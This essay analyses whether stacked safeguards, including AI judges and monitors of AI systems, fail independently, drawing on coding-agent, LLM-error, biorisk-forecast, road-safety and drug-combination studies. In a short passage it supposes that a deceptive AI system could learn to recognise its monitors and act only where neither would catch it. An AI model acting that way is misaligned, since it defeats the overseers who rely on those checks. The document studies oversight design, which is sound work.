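In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 programmers at two universities each write, without communicating, a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. After each version passed 200 test cases, they ran it on a million more. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain, and *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010) quotes their conclusion that the assumption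 of independence "does not hold".

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI programmers. They gave the original specification to five coding systems running 23 models and requested versions in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 cases. On the next million cases, at least two versions failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many versions made the same geometric mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they measured the circle that passes through all three, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. The mistake appeared in all three languages and across several coding systems.

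Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 inputs for a single version to 131 for a group of three. But one version failed on 10,469 inputs, which is over half of all the failures among single versions. The other 47 averaged about 173, so most of the improvement comes from outvoting one bad program. Voting can't correct the shared mistake when two of the three versions contain it.

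Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, ran a broader test with 224 programming problems and 12 models. On average, 66% of the program pairs for a problem failed on the same tests significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. On extreme inputs, such as the largest ones a problem allows, the figure was 72%. Combining five programs by vote raised the share of problems solved perfectly from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Changing the instructions to the model made almost no difference.

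The researchers also read about 650 faulty programs by hand. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of the failures came from the same misguided shortcut. Comparing which tests two safeguards fail can therefore understate how much they have in common.

### Do better models make more similar mistakes?

The question matters because companies increasingly use AI systems to check other AI systems. If models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve, the failures of these safeguards will overlap more as the potential harm from a failure grows.

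Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that more accurate language models made more similar mistakes. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each one with models of similar accuracy from other developers. Their measure of similarity corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Harder questions explained little of the trend.

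Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same trend in more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Some of this agreement comes from the questions rather than from similarities between the models. A wrong answer can be tempting to any model, and *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) traces some near-unanimous "errors" to flaws in the test itself.

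Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite trend in programs, where stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. This is probably because weak models all make the same simple errors, which strong models avoid. The tasks also differed, since Goel and Kim relied mainly on multiple-choice questions. It is therefore too early to conclude that failures generally become more similar as models improve, but all three studies found much more overlap than independent failures would produce.

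Joint failure can also be more common than the figures for pairs imply. Chen gave 330 maths problems to 67 AI models from 21 providers, and all 67 got the same 17 problems (5.2%) wrong. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlation between every pair of AI models predicts only 2.3%. Seventeen problems are a small sample, but Chen found a similar excess in programming tasks.

Data on pairs of safeguards aren't enough to determine how often all the safeguards fail together. Suppose three safeguards each fail half the time, and any two of them are independent. If all three are independent, they fail together 12.5% of the time. If the third instead fails exactly when the first two both fail or both work, all three fail together 25% of the time. If it fails exactly when only one of the first two does, they never all fail together. The failure rates for every pair are the same in all three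 cases.

A test's format can also hide a shared blind spot. When Chen used multiple-choice science questions, at least one model got each question right. But when models had to write their own answers to 79 of these questions, all of them failed on the same ten. With four options and dozens of models, at least one model usually guesses correctly.

Similar errors are also a problem when several AI systems estimate the same risk. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three AI models, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If three forecasts have equally large errors with a correlation of 0.77, averaging them reduces the variance of the error by only 15%, whereas it would fall by 67% if the errors were independent.

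### A different safeguard or a better one?

Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique with unusual failure modes to a more reliable one that fails in the same conditions as the rest. Many experiments with groups of models seem to support improving the best one instead. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 was right, but the majority often chose the same wrong option. In Nogueira and colleagues' study, the strongest model alone was 98% reliable, and no combination beat it. Chen found that on hard questions, groups of three that voted scored an average of ten percentage points below their best member.

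These results are weaker evidence about safeguards than they seem. Two poor members can outvote a good one, but a weak safeguard can't overrule a strong one if any safeguard can stop a dangerous action on its own. Adding a weak safeguard does cause more false alarms, and an operator who tires of them may switch it off. Even in votes, diversity helped when the members were similarly accurate. Chen found that a mixed group of such models scored about 2.7 points higher than repeated answers from the single best model.

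For a stack, what matters is how often a new safeguard fails in the cases that get past the others. Its overall failure rate can be a poor guide to that. Take the two safeguards that each fail 10% of the time in the easy world and 90% in the hard one, and suppose that a funder can pay to change or replace the second:

| Second safeguard | Fails in easy world | Fails in hard world | Fails overall | Both fail |
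|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 10% | 90% | 50% | 41% |
| Improved in the easy world | 1% | 90% | 45.5% | 40.6% |
| Replaced by a weaker one that difficulty doesn't affect | 60% | 60% | 60% | 30% |
| Replaced by a much weaker one of the same kind | 90% | 90% | 90% | 45% |
| Improved in the hard world | 10% | 50% | 30% | 23% |

The weaker but different safeguard beats the original, even though it fails more often overall. It would still do so at any failure rate below 82%, which is how often the original fails once the first safeguard has failed. The much weaker replacement makes things worse, despite also being different. Improving the existing safeguard is best if the improvement reduces failures in the hard world. But developers may choose the improvement that is easiest to test, which is likely to be in the easy world, where it changes almost nothing.

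Yang found both effects in checks that decide whether an AI system's proposed action is safe to carry out. One check applied fixed rules and the others were AI judges. Two judges each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions, and together they missed 5.2%, nearly five times the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent. The rules alone missed 13.4%, more than either judge, but the rules and one judge together missed only 1.3%, almost exactly the rate expected under independence. Under a stricter definition of a miss, adding more rules cut the rules' own misses by a fifth but caught nothing that the panels of three judges had let through.

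That near-independence may not carry over to unfamiliar situations. The rules missed 53% of actions in a set they hadn't been tuned for, and the misses of paired rules and judges were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. The hidden-difficulty model predicts this when a case is hard for every layer.

Funders also have to work out which safeguards differ. Coming from separate companies or research teams is poor evidence that they do. Engineering standards require checkers to be technically, managerially and financially independent of the developer, but Ghanem points out that two firms can meet that test while using the same model or training on the same public data. Ghanem proposes comparing how often a checker misses the developer's own flaws with how often it misses flaws from elsewhere. If it misses 30% of the developer's flaws and 10% of the others, the checker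 and developer share blind spots. Nobody has yet measured this across systems that write, defend and test the same software.

A safeguard designed to complement another can turn out to nearly duplicate it. Goel and colleagues give the example of unlearning, which aims to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Researchers proposed it as an addition to refusal training, which teaches a model to decline dangerous requests, but later work found that the two functioned similarly.

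It may be possible to choose models in advance that are less likely to make the same errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared the text that 38 models wrote in reply to open-ended prompts, using a compression program to detect shared patterns. Models that wrote less alike also shared fewer errors on ten unrelated tests. The most different pairs still agreed on errors more than chance would predict, but the excess was about half that of the most similar pairs. The overall relationship was weak, with a correlation of about −0.2 after allowing for accuracy and similarity of meaning.

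Removing the shared cause is sometimes better than choosing between the layers. Ron and colleagues traced many of the joint failures to parts of the specification that were hard or ambiguous. A clearer specification could correct several versions at once, while a new version written from the old text might well repeat the mistake.

### Opponents who look for the overlap

All these failure rates are averages over cases that were not chosen to defeat the safeguards, so they do not apply to an opponent who can try again or who knows where the safeguards are weak.

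Suppose each attempt independently has a 1% chance of getting past all the layers, as in the beta-factor example. The chance that at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds is then 63%, and adding more layers with the same weakness barely changes it. If ten layers were independent, that chance would be about one in a hundred million. An opponent who can identify the shared weakness needs fewer attempts to succeed.

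Yang therefore warns against relying on the near-independence of rules and judges to stop someone who targets the cases that both miss. The same caution applies to AI systems that might deceive their developers. Two safeguards could fail independently in tests on cooperative systems, but a system that had learned to recognise both might act only when neither would catch it.

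## What measured and forecast combinations show

Researchers can test a combination rule directly if they know the risk in all four groups of a factorial trial: neither measure, A alone, B alone and both. Each rule uses the first three risks to predict the fourth. If researchers assign people to the groups at random, any large difference between the groups probably comes from the treatments. The data on asbestos and smoking allowed the same comparison without random assignment.

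Such trials need many participants. Researchers can estimate A's average effect by comparing everyone who got A with everyone who didn't. To estimate the interaction, they must compare A's effect among people who also got B with its effect among people who didn't get B, and each of those effects is estimated from only half the participants. The interaction's standard error is therefore twice as large, so detecting an interaction as big as A's average effect takes about four times as many people. The number of groups doubles with each added measure, so five measures need 32 groups.

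Nobody can run this trial on AI catastrophes, but experts can forecast the risk in all four situations. Their forecasts show what they believe about a combination, not how it would work, so an expert who multiplies risk ratios in their head will seem to confirm the multiplicative rule even if the rule is wrong.

### Forecasts of an AI-enabled epidemic

The closest AI example is the Forecasting Research Institute's July 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. Its participants were 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments. They estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people.

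The median expert put this risk at 0.3%. The median rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and fell back to 0.4% if two kinds of safeguard were also in place. The first required leading AI models to be proprietary and protected against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's restrictions. The second legally required companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders.

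The institute calls the 0.3% a baseline, but the baseline risk for judging the two safeguards is 1.25%. The headline figures therefore cover two of the four situations, neither and both. Every rule can reproduce the fall from 1.25% to 0.4% if it starts from suitable separate effects, so the test depends on the risk with one safeguard alone. If the two are equally effective, the rules imply these figures:

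| How the safeguards combine | Risk with either one alone |
|---|---|
| Each makes the other redundant | 0.40% |
| They multiply, but only on the risk that AI adds | 0.61% |
| They multiply on the whole risk | 0.71% |
| Their percentage-point cuts add | 0.83% |
| Neither works without the other | 1.25% |

The gaps can be wider if one safeguard accounts for most of the reduction. Suppose the model safeguards alone would leave a risk of 0.5%. Screening alone would then leave 0.78% if the safeguards' effects multiply on the added risk, 1.0% if they multiply on the whole risk, and 1.15% if the reductions add.

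At these low probabilities, multiplying risks, odds or hazards gives results that differ by only about a thousandth of a percentage point, so even a complete set of answers couldn't show which to multiply. A forecaster with a baseline of 80% would still have to choose between them on other grounds.

### Risk that was there before AI

In the second row of the table, 0.3 points of the 1.25% count as background risk, and the rule applies only to the other 0.95 points. This distinction matters most when both safeguards look strong. If each alone would leave 0.5%, multiplying on the whole risk predicts 0.2% with both, which is less than the 0.3% risk before AI made influenza easier to produce. Multiplying on only the added risk predicts 0.34%.

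A prediction below 0.3% isn't necessarily wrong, but it needs a reason. Screening could provide one, because it might stop a skilled person who never needed AI. Protections against jailbreaks can't stop that person, and neither safeguard does much about a virus that escapes from a laboratory. Anyone who predicts 0.2% should be able to say which of the older dangers the safeguards remove. (The 0.3% isn't a pure figure for a world without AI either, since it includes whatever chance the experts gave to AI advances before 2028.)

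The model safeguards combine two measures that depend on each other. Protections against jailbreaks achieve little if people can download an equally capable model and remove its safeguards, and a ban on such downloads achieves little if anyone can jailbreak the proprietary models. Researchers can't detect this dependence if their survey treats the two as one measure. Separating them and keeping screening as a third measure would require eight forecasts instead of four.

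### Why medians can mislead

A median is the middle answer to one question, and a different person may give the middle answer to the next. Medians therefore needn't combine as one person's beliefs do. Here are three invented experts who all start from a 1% risk and all multiply risk ratios exactly:

| | A alone | B alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.04% |
| Second expert | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.45% |
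| Third expert | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.45% |
| Median | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.45% |

Multiplying the medians gives a joint risk of 0.25%, but the median joint forecast is 0.45%. A reader who saw only the last row would conclude that A and B overlap heavily, although every expert treated them as independent. With other numbers, the medians can make the measures appear to strengthen each other when no expert thinks they do.

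Averages avoid the problem for the additive rule. If every expert adds percentage points, the average forecasts add too, but they generally don't multiply when every expert multiplies. Survey researchers should therefore apply each rule to each person's first three answers, compare the prediction with that person's fourth answer, and only then summarise the errors. They could also ask about the overlap directly: "In the cases that screening fails to stop, how often would the model safeguards have worked?"

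The sample is another weakness. According to *We don’t know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics*, the institute invited about 1,500 experts, so the 46 who took part were about 3%. It had told invitees to expect 5 to 15 hours of work, and people already worried about engineered viruses may be more willing to give that much time.

The participants also misjudged AI progress. TIME reported that they gave their forecasts between December 2024 and February 2025. Most expected that AI wouldn't match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. That error makes the unconditional 0.3% estimate look out of date, though it doesn't directly undermine their answers about what would happen if AI reached a given ability.

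### How forecasts moved after a laboratory trial

In a later study by the institute, forecasters got data on one step towards an epidemic. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 forecasters about a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting three laboratory tasks relevant to rebuilding a virus. Some novices had only the internet, and the rest also had AI models from mid-2025.

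The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the AI group to complete all three tasks. The results were 6.6% and 5.2%, a difference that chance could easily explain. When 65 of the forecasters answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it alone and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters had also learned one another's predictions by then, so the trial may not account for the whole change. (This study counted outbreaks that caused 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, so its figures aren't strictly comparable with those from July 2025.)

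The small change makes sense if novices' laboratory skills affect only part of the risk, and forecasters' answers to some hypothetical questions support this. Their median forecast was 0.3% if 5% of novices with AI succeeded in a future trial, 0.7% if 25% did and 1.3% if 50% did. These figures lie close to a straight line that starts at 0.2% when no novices succeed and rises by 0.02 percentage points for each extra percentage point of novices who do.

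If we take that line literally, a safeguard that halves the novices' success rate from 25% to 12.5% lowers the total risk from 0.7% to 0.45%, a cut of 36%. A second, independent safeguard that halves the success rate again lowers the total risk to 0.33%. Multiplying the original 0.7% by the first safeguard's risk ratio twice would instead give 0.29%. The line comes from medians, so it's only a rough guide to what any individual believed, but it's what we would expect if some of the risk comes from a separate route that neither safeguard affects.

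### Multiplying crash factors

Road safety has far more outcome data than AI safety. Engineers express the effect of a road improvement as a crash modification factor (CMF), which they multiply by the expected number of crashes. A CMF of 0.8 means 20% fewer crashes. When engineers make several improvements at one site, they usually multiply the CMFs together.

The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) cites the *Highway Safety Manual*'s advice to multiply no more than three factors. It also warns that the product can overestimate the benefit when improvements target the same type of crash, as chevron signs and wider shoulders on a bend do. According to an FHWA memo, engineers still rely on such rules because few studies have measured particular combinations, measuring all the likely ones would take enormous effort, and nobody had rigorously tested the existing guidance.

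The Texas Department of Transportation's manual *Crash Modification Factors (CMFs)* describes a more cautious method that counts only the most effective improvement. The department intends it for improvements that overlap heavily and warns that it will probably underestimate the benefit in other cases. For the forecaster's A and B, this method would leave the risk at 40%.

The Norwegian researcher Rune Elvik compared two models of combined effects in 2009. The common residuals model is ordinary multiplication. (A residual is the share of crashes that remains, so it's the same as the CMF.) The dominant common residuals model assumes that the most effective measure weakens the others. It raises the product to the power of the smallest residual:

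(r₁ × r₂ × …)^(r_min)

Take a road with 100 expected crashes and two improvements with factors of 0.8 and 0.9:

| Method | Crashes expected with both |
|---|---|
| Add the reductions | 70 |
| Multiply the factors | 72 |
| Dominant common residuals | 77 |
| Count only the better improvement | 80 |

Elvik found only a few studies of several measures used at the same places, and their results were consistent with both models. But a study of a safety programme in Victoria, Australia, from 1990 to 1996 indicated that measures had weaker effects in combination. This is some evidence that multiplication overstates the benefit, but it doesn't show by how much in general.

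Forecasters shouldn't use the dominant formula for large effects. With A's ratio of 0.5 and B's of 0.6, it gives (0.5 × 0.6)^0.5, or 0.55, which puts the joint risk at 44%. That is higher than the 40% with A alone, although nothing in the example suggests that B does harm. The formula gives sensible results for the road improvements above because each removes only a small share of the crashes.

The warning about crash types is more useful. Suppose an intersection has 100 crashes a year, of which 40 involve pedestrians and 60 involve turning cars. Pedestrian signals prevent half of the first kind and a new turning lane prevents a third of the second kind, so either one by itself reduces the total to 80. Together they reduce it to 60, which matches the sum of their separate reductions, while multiplying the two overall factors (0.8 × 0.8) gives 64. The reductions add exactly because engineers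 count crashes, and a site can have several in a year. Reductions in the probability of at least one crash would not add in the same way.

Multiplying the effects of improvements within one type of crash again assumes that they are independent, but chevrons and wider shoulders may mainly help the same inattentive drivers. *Exploration and comparison of crash modification factors for multiple treatments* compared several methods' predictions with the measured effects of combined improvements on rural roads. Some methods were more accurate than others, and the paper's main advice was to apply the methods separately to each type of crash and level of injury.

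Norwegian cost–benefit work supports the same conclusion. The European Commission's *Promising road safety measures based on cost-benefit analyses* lists the effect that each of 39 measures has on its own, and states that readers can compare these effects but can't add them. Elvik (2014) concludes that the interactions between measures are so poorly understood that a policy analysis can give only a range of likely outcomes. Forecasters of AI catastrophe should expect a wider range, because they have no equivalent of the crash counts that road engineers can collect before and after changing a junction.

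### Cancer drugs and the best-drug model

Palmer and Sorger (2017), in *Combination Cancer Therapy Can Confer Benefit via Patient-to-Patient Variability*, proposed that many cancer drug combinations work because tumours differ, so a patient who gets two drugs has two chances of getting one that works. Under this model, which they call independent drug action, each patient benefits only from the drug that suits their tumour better. It is a simpler explanation than the drugs strengthening each other inside the tumour, which cancer researchers often hope for.

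They tested the model on human tumours transplanted into mice and on 15 clinical trials. BioWorld's *In drug combinations, superiority without synergy* reports that the model could explain the benefit of combinations in most cases. This surprised Palmer, who had set out to find the molecular reasons they work.

In a melanoma trial of the drugs ipilimumab and nivolumab, for example, half of the patients on both drugs went more than 13 months without their disease getting worse, compared with three and seven months for the drugs alone, according to Harvard Medical School's *Combination Rethink*. The combined median can exceed the sum of the separate medians even if the drugs don't strengthen each other, because medians don't show how many patients do unusually well. Suppose, using invented percentages, that 21% of patients on one drug and 37% on the other would still be stable after 13 months.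 If responses to the drugs are unrelated, 21% + 37% − 8%, or 50%, would be stable on the combination, and the median would be 13 months.

This is the Bliss formula, which *Developing combination strategies using PD-1 checkpoint inhibitors to treat cancer* gives as a test for whether two drugs contribute independently. *Fool’s gold, lost treasures, and the randomized clinical trial* gives a hypothetical case in which one drug helps 25% of patients, another helps a different 20%, and the pair helps 45%. The Bliss formula would predict 40%.

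"Independent drug action" means that each patient gets the benefit of one drug. The term doesn't imply statistical independence, since responses to the drugs can still be correlated across patients. One source of this correlation is cross-resistance, in which a tumour that resists one drug also tends to resist the other. Palmer and Sorger give low cross-resistance as a reason why the combinations work so well. Replacing patients with possible futures turns this model into the earlier picture of overlapping lists of scenarios.

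Larger tests also support the model. Ling and Huang (2020), in *Computationally predicting clinical drug combination efficacy with cancer cell line screens*, used the effects of single drugs on cancer cells to predict the effects of more than 5,000 combinations tested in the laboratory. The correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.93. For 26 trials of first-line treatments, their method predicted with more than 84% accuracy whether the combination would bring a statistically significant improvement.

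A correlation of 0.93 does not by itself show that one rule predicts combined effects better than another. Under almost any rule, two strong drugs usually make a stronger combination than two weak ones, so other rules could also produce high correlations. Comparing the rules' errors on the same combinations would be a better test.

Newer evidence from bladder cancer also favours a different model. *Additivity, Not Synergy, Underlies the Efficacy of Current Combination Regimens* (2026) attributes the success of current combinations to additivity, meaning that drugs can each help the same patient without strengthening each other. It also finds that multiplying hazard ratios doesn't give a specific prediction of how long patients will go before their disease gets worse.

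Under one common definition, given in *Interpreting Randomized Controlled Trials*, two drugs are additive if half a dose of each works as well as a full dose of one. This is different from adding percentage points. The same review warns that survival data from trials often can't distinguish additivity from synergy, so the dispute between the best-drug model and its rivals may be hard to settle even with thousands of patients.

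The cancer results show that treatments can have a large joint benefit without making each other more effective. They are weaker support for assuming that AI safeguards fail independently, because Palmer and Sorger studied many combinations already approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, and doctors have reasons to pair drugs that work in different ways. The three feedback techniques that AI companies can easily combine share most of their known failure modes, which makes them more like drugs with high cross-resistance.

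### What could stand in for catastrophes

An epidemic or an AI takeover requires several steps, and researchers can test safeguards at some of them. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) splits the danger from lone attackers into six factors: how many people of each type exist, how many could make a virus, how many would get past practical obstacles, how many would try, how often an attack would start an epidemic and how many people it would kill. Righetti estimates that, without further safeguards, AI help with laboratory work and planning could raise the yearly probability of such an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0%. The median estimates from 11 reviewers were 0.1% and 0.6%.

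The structure shows why the effects of screening and model safeguards might not simply multiply. Screening makes the practical obstacles harder to pass, while an AI system could help with both the laboratory work and evading screening. A model safeguard that withholds both kinds of help would then make screening more effective. Righetti also notes, as Murray and colleagues did for cyberattacks, that better chances of success may attract more attempts.

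Righetti suggests realistic tests of how well screening works. A factorial version could have authorised testers try to order a harmless substitute, with four groups covering each combination of screening and model safeguards being present or absent. The trial would measure how the two safeguards combine at the DNA-ordering step. It would not measure how many people want to cause an epidemic, or risks that don't involve buying DNA, so estimating total risk from the result would still require a model of the other routes.

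Near misses are another possible source of data. Suppose two monitors watch the same AI systems for dangerous behaviour. Over a year, A catches 90 incidents and B catches 60, including 45 that both catch. If the monitors work independently, A's catching 45 of B's 60 incidents implies that it catches about three quarters of all incidents, so there were about 120 incidents and both monitors missed about 15. But the logs would look the same if there had also been 50 incidents that neither monitor could detect. Records of caught incidents show how many both monitors caught, but estimating how many both missed requires assuming the independence that the forecaster wants to test.

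Planted incidents avoid this problem because the testers know how many there are. If each of two monitors misses 5% of 2,000 planted incidents, both should miss about five of the same incidents if they fail independently. If they both miss 20, their failures are clearly related, even though the correlation is only about 0.16. Measuring rarer joint failures requires much larger tests. If no joint failure occurs in 2,000 tries, the true rate could still be as high as 0.15% at the 95% confidence level. That is 1,500 times the rate expected from two independent safeguards that each fail once in a thousand tries.

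## Which intervention looks most important

A government that can afford only one safety measure needs to know which would leave the lower risk, and it doesn't need a combination rule for that. If someone has estimated both measures from the same baseline, the risk difference, risk ratio, odds ratio and hazard ratio all rank them in the same order, because each shows a stronger effect when the remaining risk is lower. The forecaster estimates a 40% risk with A and 48% with B, so all four rank A above B.

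The size of A's lead over B depends on the scale, which matters once the measures have prices. Suppose A costs $130 million and B costs $100 million. For every $100 million, A removes 30.8 percentage points and B removes 32, so B is better value. But A is better value if we count how many times each measure halves the risk, because A halves it once, or 0.77 times per $100 million, while B's cut of two fifths equals 0.74 of a halving. Counting halvings suits a funder who is assembling many independent measures, because the final risk then depends only on the total number of halvings. If the measures block separate scenarios, their cuts add, so percentage points are more suitable.

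### Effects from different baselines

The order itself can reverse when the estimates start from different baselines. Suppose one group of experts thinks that measure X would cut a 90% risk to 80%, and another group thinks that measure Y would cut a 20% risk to 15%. A government that puts the risk at 50% has to convert both estimates to its own baseline:

| What stays constant | Effect of X | Effect of Y | 50% risk with X | 50% risk with Y | Better measure |
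|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | 10 points | 5 points | 40.0% | 45.0% | X |
| Risk ratio | 0.889 | 0.750 | 44.4% | 37.5% | Y |
| Odds ratio | 0.444 | 0.706 | 30.8% | 41.4% | X |
| Hazard ratio | 0.699 | 0.728 | 38.4% | 39.6% | X |

X removes only a ninth of the risk, but it doubles the chance of survival, from 10% to 20%. Y removes a quarter of the risk and raises the chance of survival by only a sixteenth. An odds ratio is the risk ratio divided by the survival ratio, so it reflects the doubling under X, which the risk ratio does not.

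Changing the common baseline wouldn't settle which measure is better, because Y is better at every baseline if risk ratios are constant, and X is better at every baseline if odds ratios are constant. The government has to ask how the measures work. If each one blocks a fixed share of would-be catastrophes, it should choose Y. If each one makes the world safer by a fixed amount, and X looked weak only because the experts assessed it in an extremely dangerous world, it should choose X. It could also avoid the conversion by asking both groups to assess both measures from a baseline of 50%.

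### Dividing the credit

If a government adopts A and B and their effects multiply, the risk falls from 80% to 24%. The final risk is the same in either order, but A's share of the 56-point cut depends on which intervention is counted first. If A comes first, it removes 40 points and B removes another 16, so A's share is 71%. If B comes first, it removes 32 points and A removes another 24, so A's share is 43%.

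The Shapley value gives each contributor the average of what it adds across all possible orders. A gets (40 + 24)/2, or 32 points, and B gets (32 + 16)/2, or 24. *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values*, which uses the method to explain the outputs of machine-learning models, notes that the shares always add up to the total effect and that the Shapley value is the only solution that satisfies a certain set of axioms.

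With two measures, Shapley values never change the order. If J is the joint cut and d₁ and d₂ are the separate cuts, the first measure's credit is

(d₁ + J − d₂)/2.

A's credit therefore exceeds B's by 8 points however much they overlap. If A blocks every scenario that B blocks, the joint cut is 40 points, with 24 credited to A and 16 to B.

With three measures, splitting the credit for overlapping reductions can change their ranking. Suppose two monitors catch exactly the same scenarios and either one alone would cut the risk by 30 points, while a third measure would cut it by 20 points in scenarios the monitors miss. Each monitor gets 15 points of credit and the third measure gets 20, so the third measure ranks first even though it cuts the risk least by itself.

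Epidemiologists use the same averaging for attributable fractions, which can otherwise add up to more than 100%. *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects* describes how the statisticians Eide and Gefeller add risk factors one at a time and record how much the joint fraction rises. In their example, smoking accounts for 41.2% of cases of chronic cough, and smoking and dust at work together account for 51.2%. Dust therefore gets 10.0% if it is added second. If dust alone accounted for 15% (an invented figure), smoking would get 36.2% when added second. Averaging over both orders would give smoking 38.7% and dust 12.5%, which add up to the joint 51.2%.

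Averaging fractions doesn't make them causal if they weren't already. *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* criticises Eide and Gefeller's definition because it compares everyone with the least exposed group, which may be healthier for some other reason. The paper warns that, taken to the extreme, this reasoning could attribute cot deaths to Swiss cheese. The monitoring tool found mostly at careful companies would get undeserved credit in the same way.

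### Credit and the next dollar

A funder deciding what to pay for next needs the sequential figure, which is the effect of adding a measure to those already in place. If the government already has A, then B is worth 16 points, and its average credit of 24 is irrelevant. Shapley values, which give that average credit, are a reasonable way to divide a prize between two teams after the fact. *Estimating and displaying population attributable fractions using the R package* defines the sequential fraction as the joint fraction for the new factor and those already removed together, minus the joint fraction for those already removed. It recommends sequential fractions for health programmes that introduce interventions gradually.

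Average credit can also greatly overstate what a measure achieves without its partner. In the earlier example of a safety technique and a law requiring its use, the research programme alone cut the risk by 2.7 points, the law alone cut it by 1.3, and the two together cut it by 13.4. Their Shapley values are 7.4 and 6.0. Someone who funded the research because of its 7.4 would get a reduction of only 2.7 points unless the law also passed.

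*Structural limits of single-barrier reform in algorithmic recourse* models a more extreme case, in which someone trying to get an algorithm's decision corrected must pass 11 barriers, such as not knowing their legal rights. If the barriers are independent, the chance of passing all of them is 0.0018%. If they were also equally hard, a person would pass each one 37% of the time, so removing one would raise the overall chance only to about 0.005%. Yet the Shapley values divide the credit quite evenly, with no barrier getting more than 11%. Those shares are little help in deciding what to reform first, because no single reform achieves much. The result also holds when the barriers are substantially correlated. With a correlation of 0.5 in the model that links the barriers, removing the best of three groups of barriers raises the chance of success to 4.5%, while a coordinated reform raises it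 to 96.8%.

### Ranking the failures in a fault tree

Reliability engineers rank the basic events in a fault tree with importance measures, which are numbers that describe each event's contribution to the total risk. Four are in common use:

- **Birnbaum importance** is the total risk if the event is certain minus the total risk if it is impossible.
- **Fussell–Vesely importance** is the probability that at least one minimal cut set containing the event occurs, divided by the total risk.
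- **Risk achievement worth** is the total risk if the event is certain, divided by the current total.
- **Risk reduction worth** is the current total divided by the total risk if the event is impossible.

In the two-route tree, misalignment and failed oversight together cause one kind of catastrophe, and a misuse attempt and failed defences cause the other. The total risk is 13.6%.

| Event | Probability | Birnbaum | Fussell–Vesely | Risk achievement worth | Risk reduction worth |
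|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 20% | 0.48 | 0.74 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Oversight fails | 50% | 0.19 | 0.74 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| Misuse attempt | 10% | 0.36 | 0.29 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| Defences fail | 40% | 0.09 | 0.29 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Failed oversight ranks well above misuse attempts by Fussell–Vesely importance but well below them by Birnbaum importance. Birnbaum importance is the difference in total risk between an event always happening and never happening. If oversight always failed, the misalignment route would have a 20% probability and the total risk would be 23.2%. If it never failed, only the misuse route would remain, at 4%, so the difference is 0.19. For misuse attempts, the total would range from 46% to 10%, a difference of 0.36. Fussell–Vesely importance is the share of the total risk that involves the event. The misalignment route has a 10% probability and the misuse route only 4%,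 so failed oversight is involved in 0.10/0.136, or 74%, of the total risk, while misuse attempts are involved in 29%.

Birnbaum importance gives the change in total risk for each percentage point by which someone changes the event's probability. Cutting misuse attempts from 10% to 9% lowers the total by 0.36 points, and cutting oversight failures from 50% to 49% lowers it by 0.19. Fussell–Vesely importance is closer to the effect of a proportional change. Preventing a tenth of oversight failures lowers the total by 0.96 points, whereas preventing a tenth of misuse attempts lowers it by 0.36. (Some engineers define it as the share of total risk that would disappear if the event became impossible. That gives 0.71 and 0.26, with the same order.)

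The best intervention therefore also depends on the scale used to measure changes in each failure's probability. A funder who expects $10 million to reduce either probability by one percentage point should follow Birnbaum's measure and work on misuse attempts. A funder who expects it to prevent a tenth of either kind of failure should work on oversight. Oversight is also the better choice if the money would halve the odds of either failure, since the total would fall by 3.2 points instead of 1.7. None of the importance measures includes the cost of changing a probability, so a funder has to estimate that separately.

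Risk achievement worth helps decide what to protect. Misuse attempts have a high value, 3.4, because they are now rare and the total risk would more than triple if they became certain. Anything that keeps them rare, such as policing or restricted access to dangerous AI systems, therefore deserves protection, even if improving it further would achieve little. Risk reduction worth shows the most that further improvement could achieve. Perfect oversight would divide the total risk by 3.4, but eliminating misuse attempts would divide it by only 1.4.

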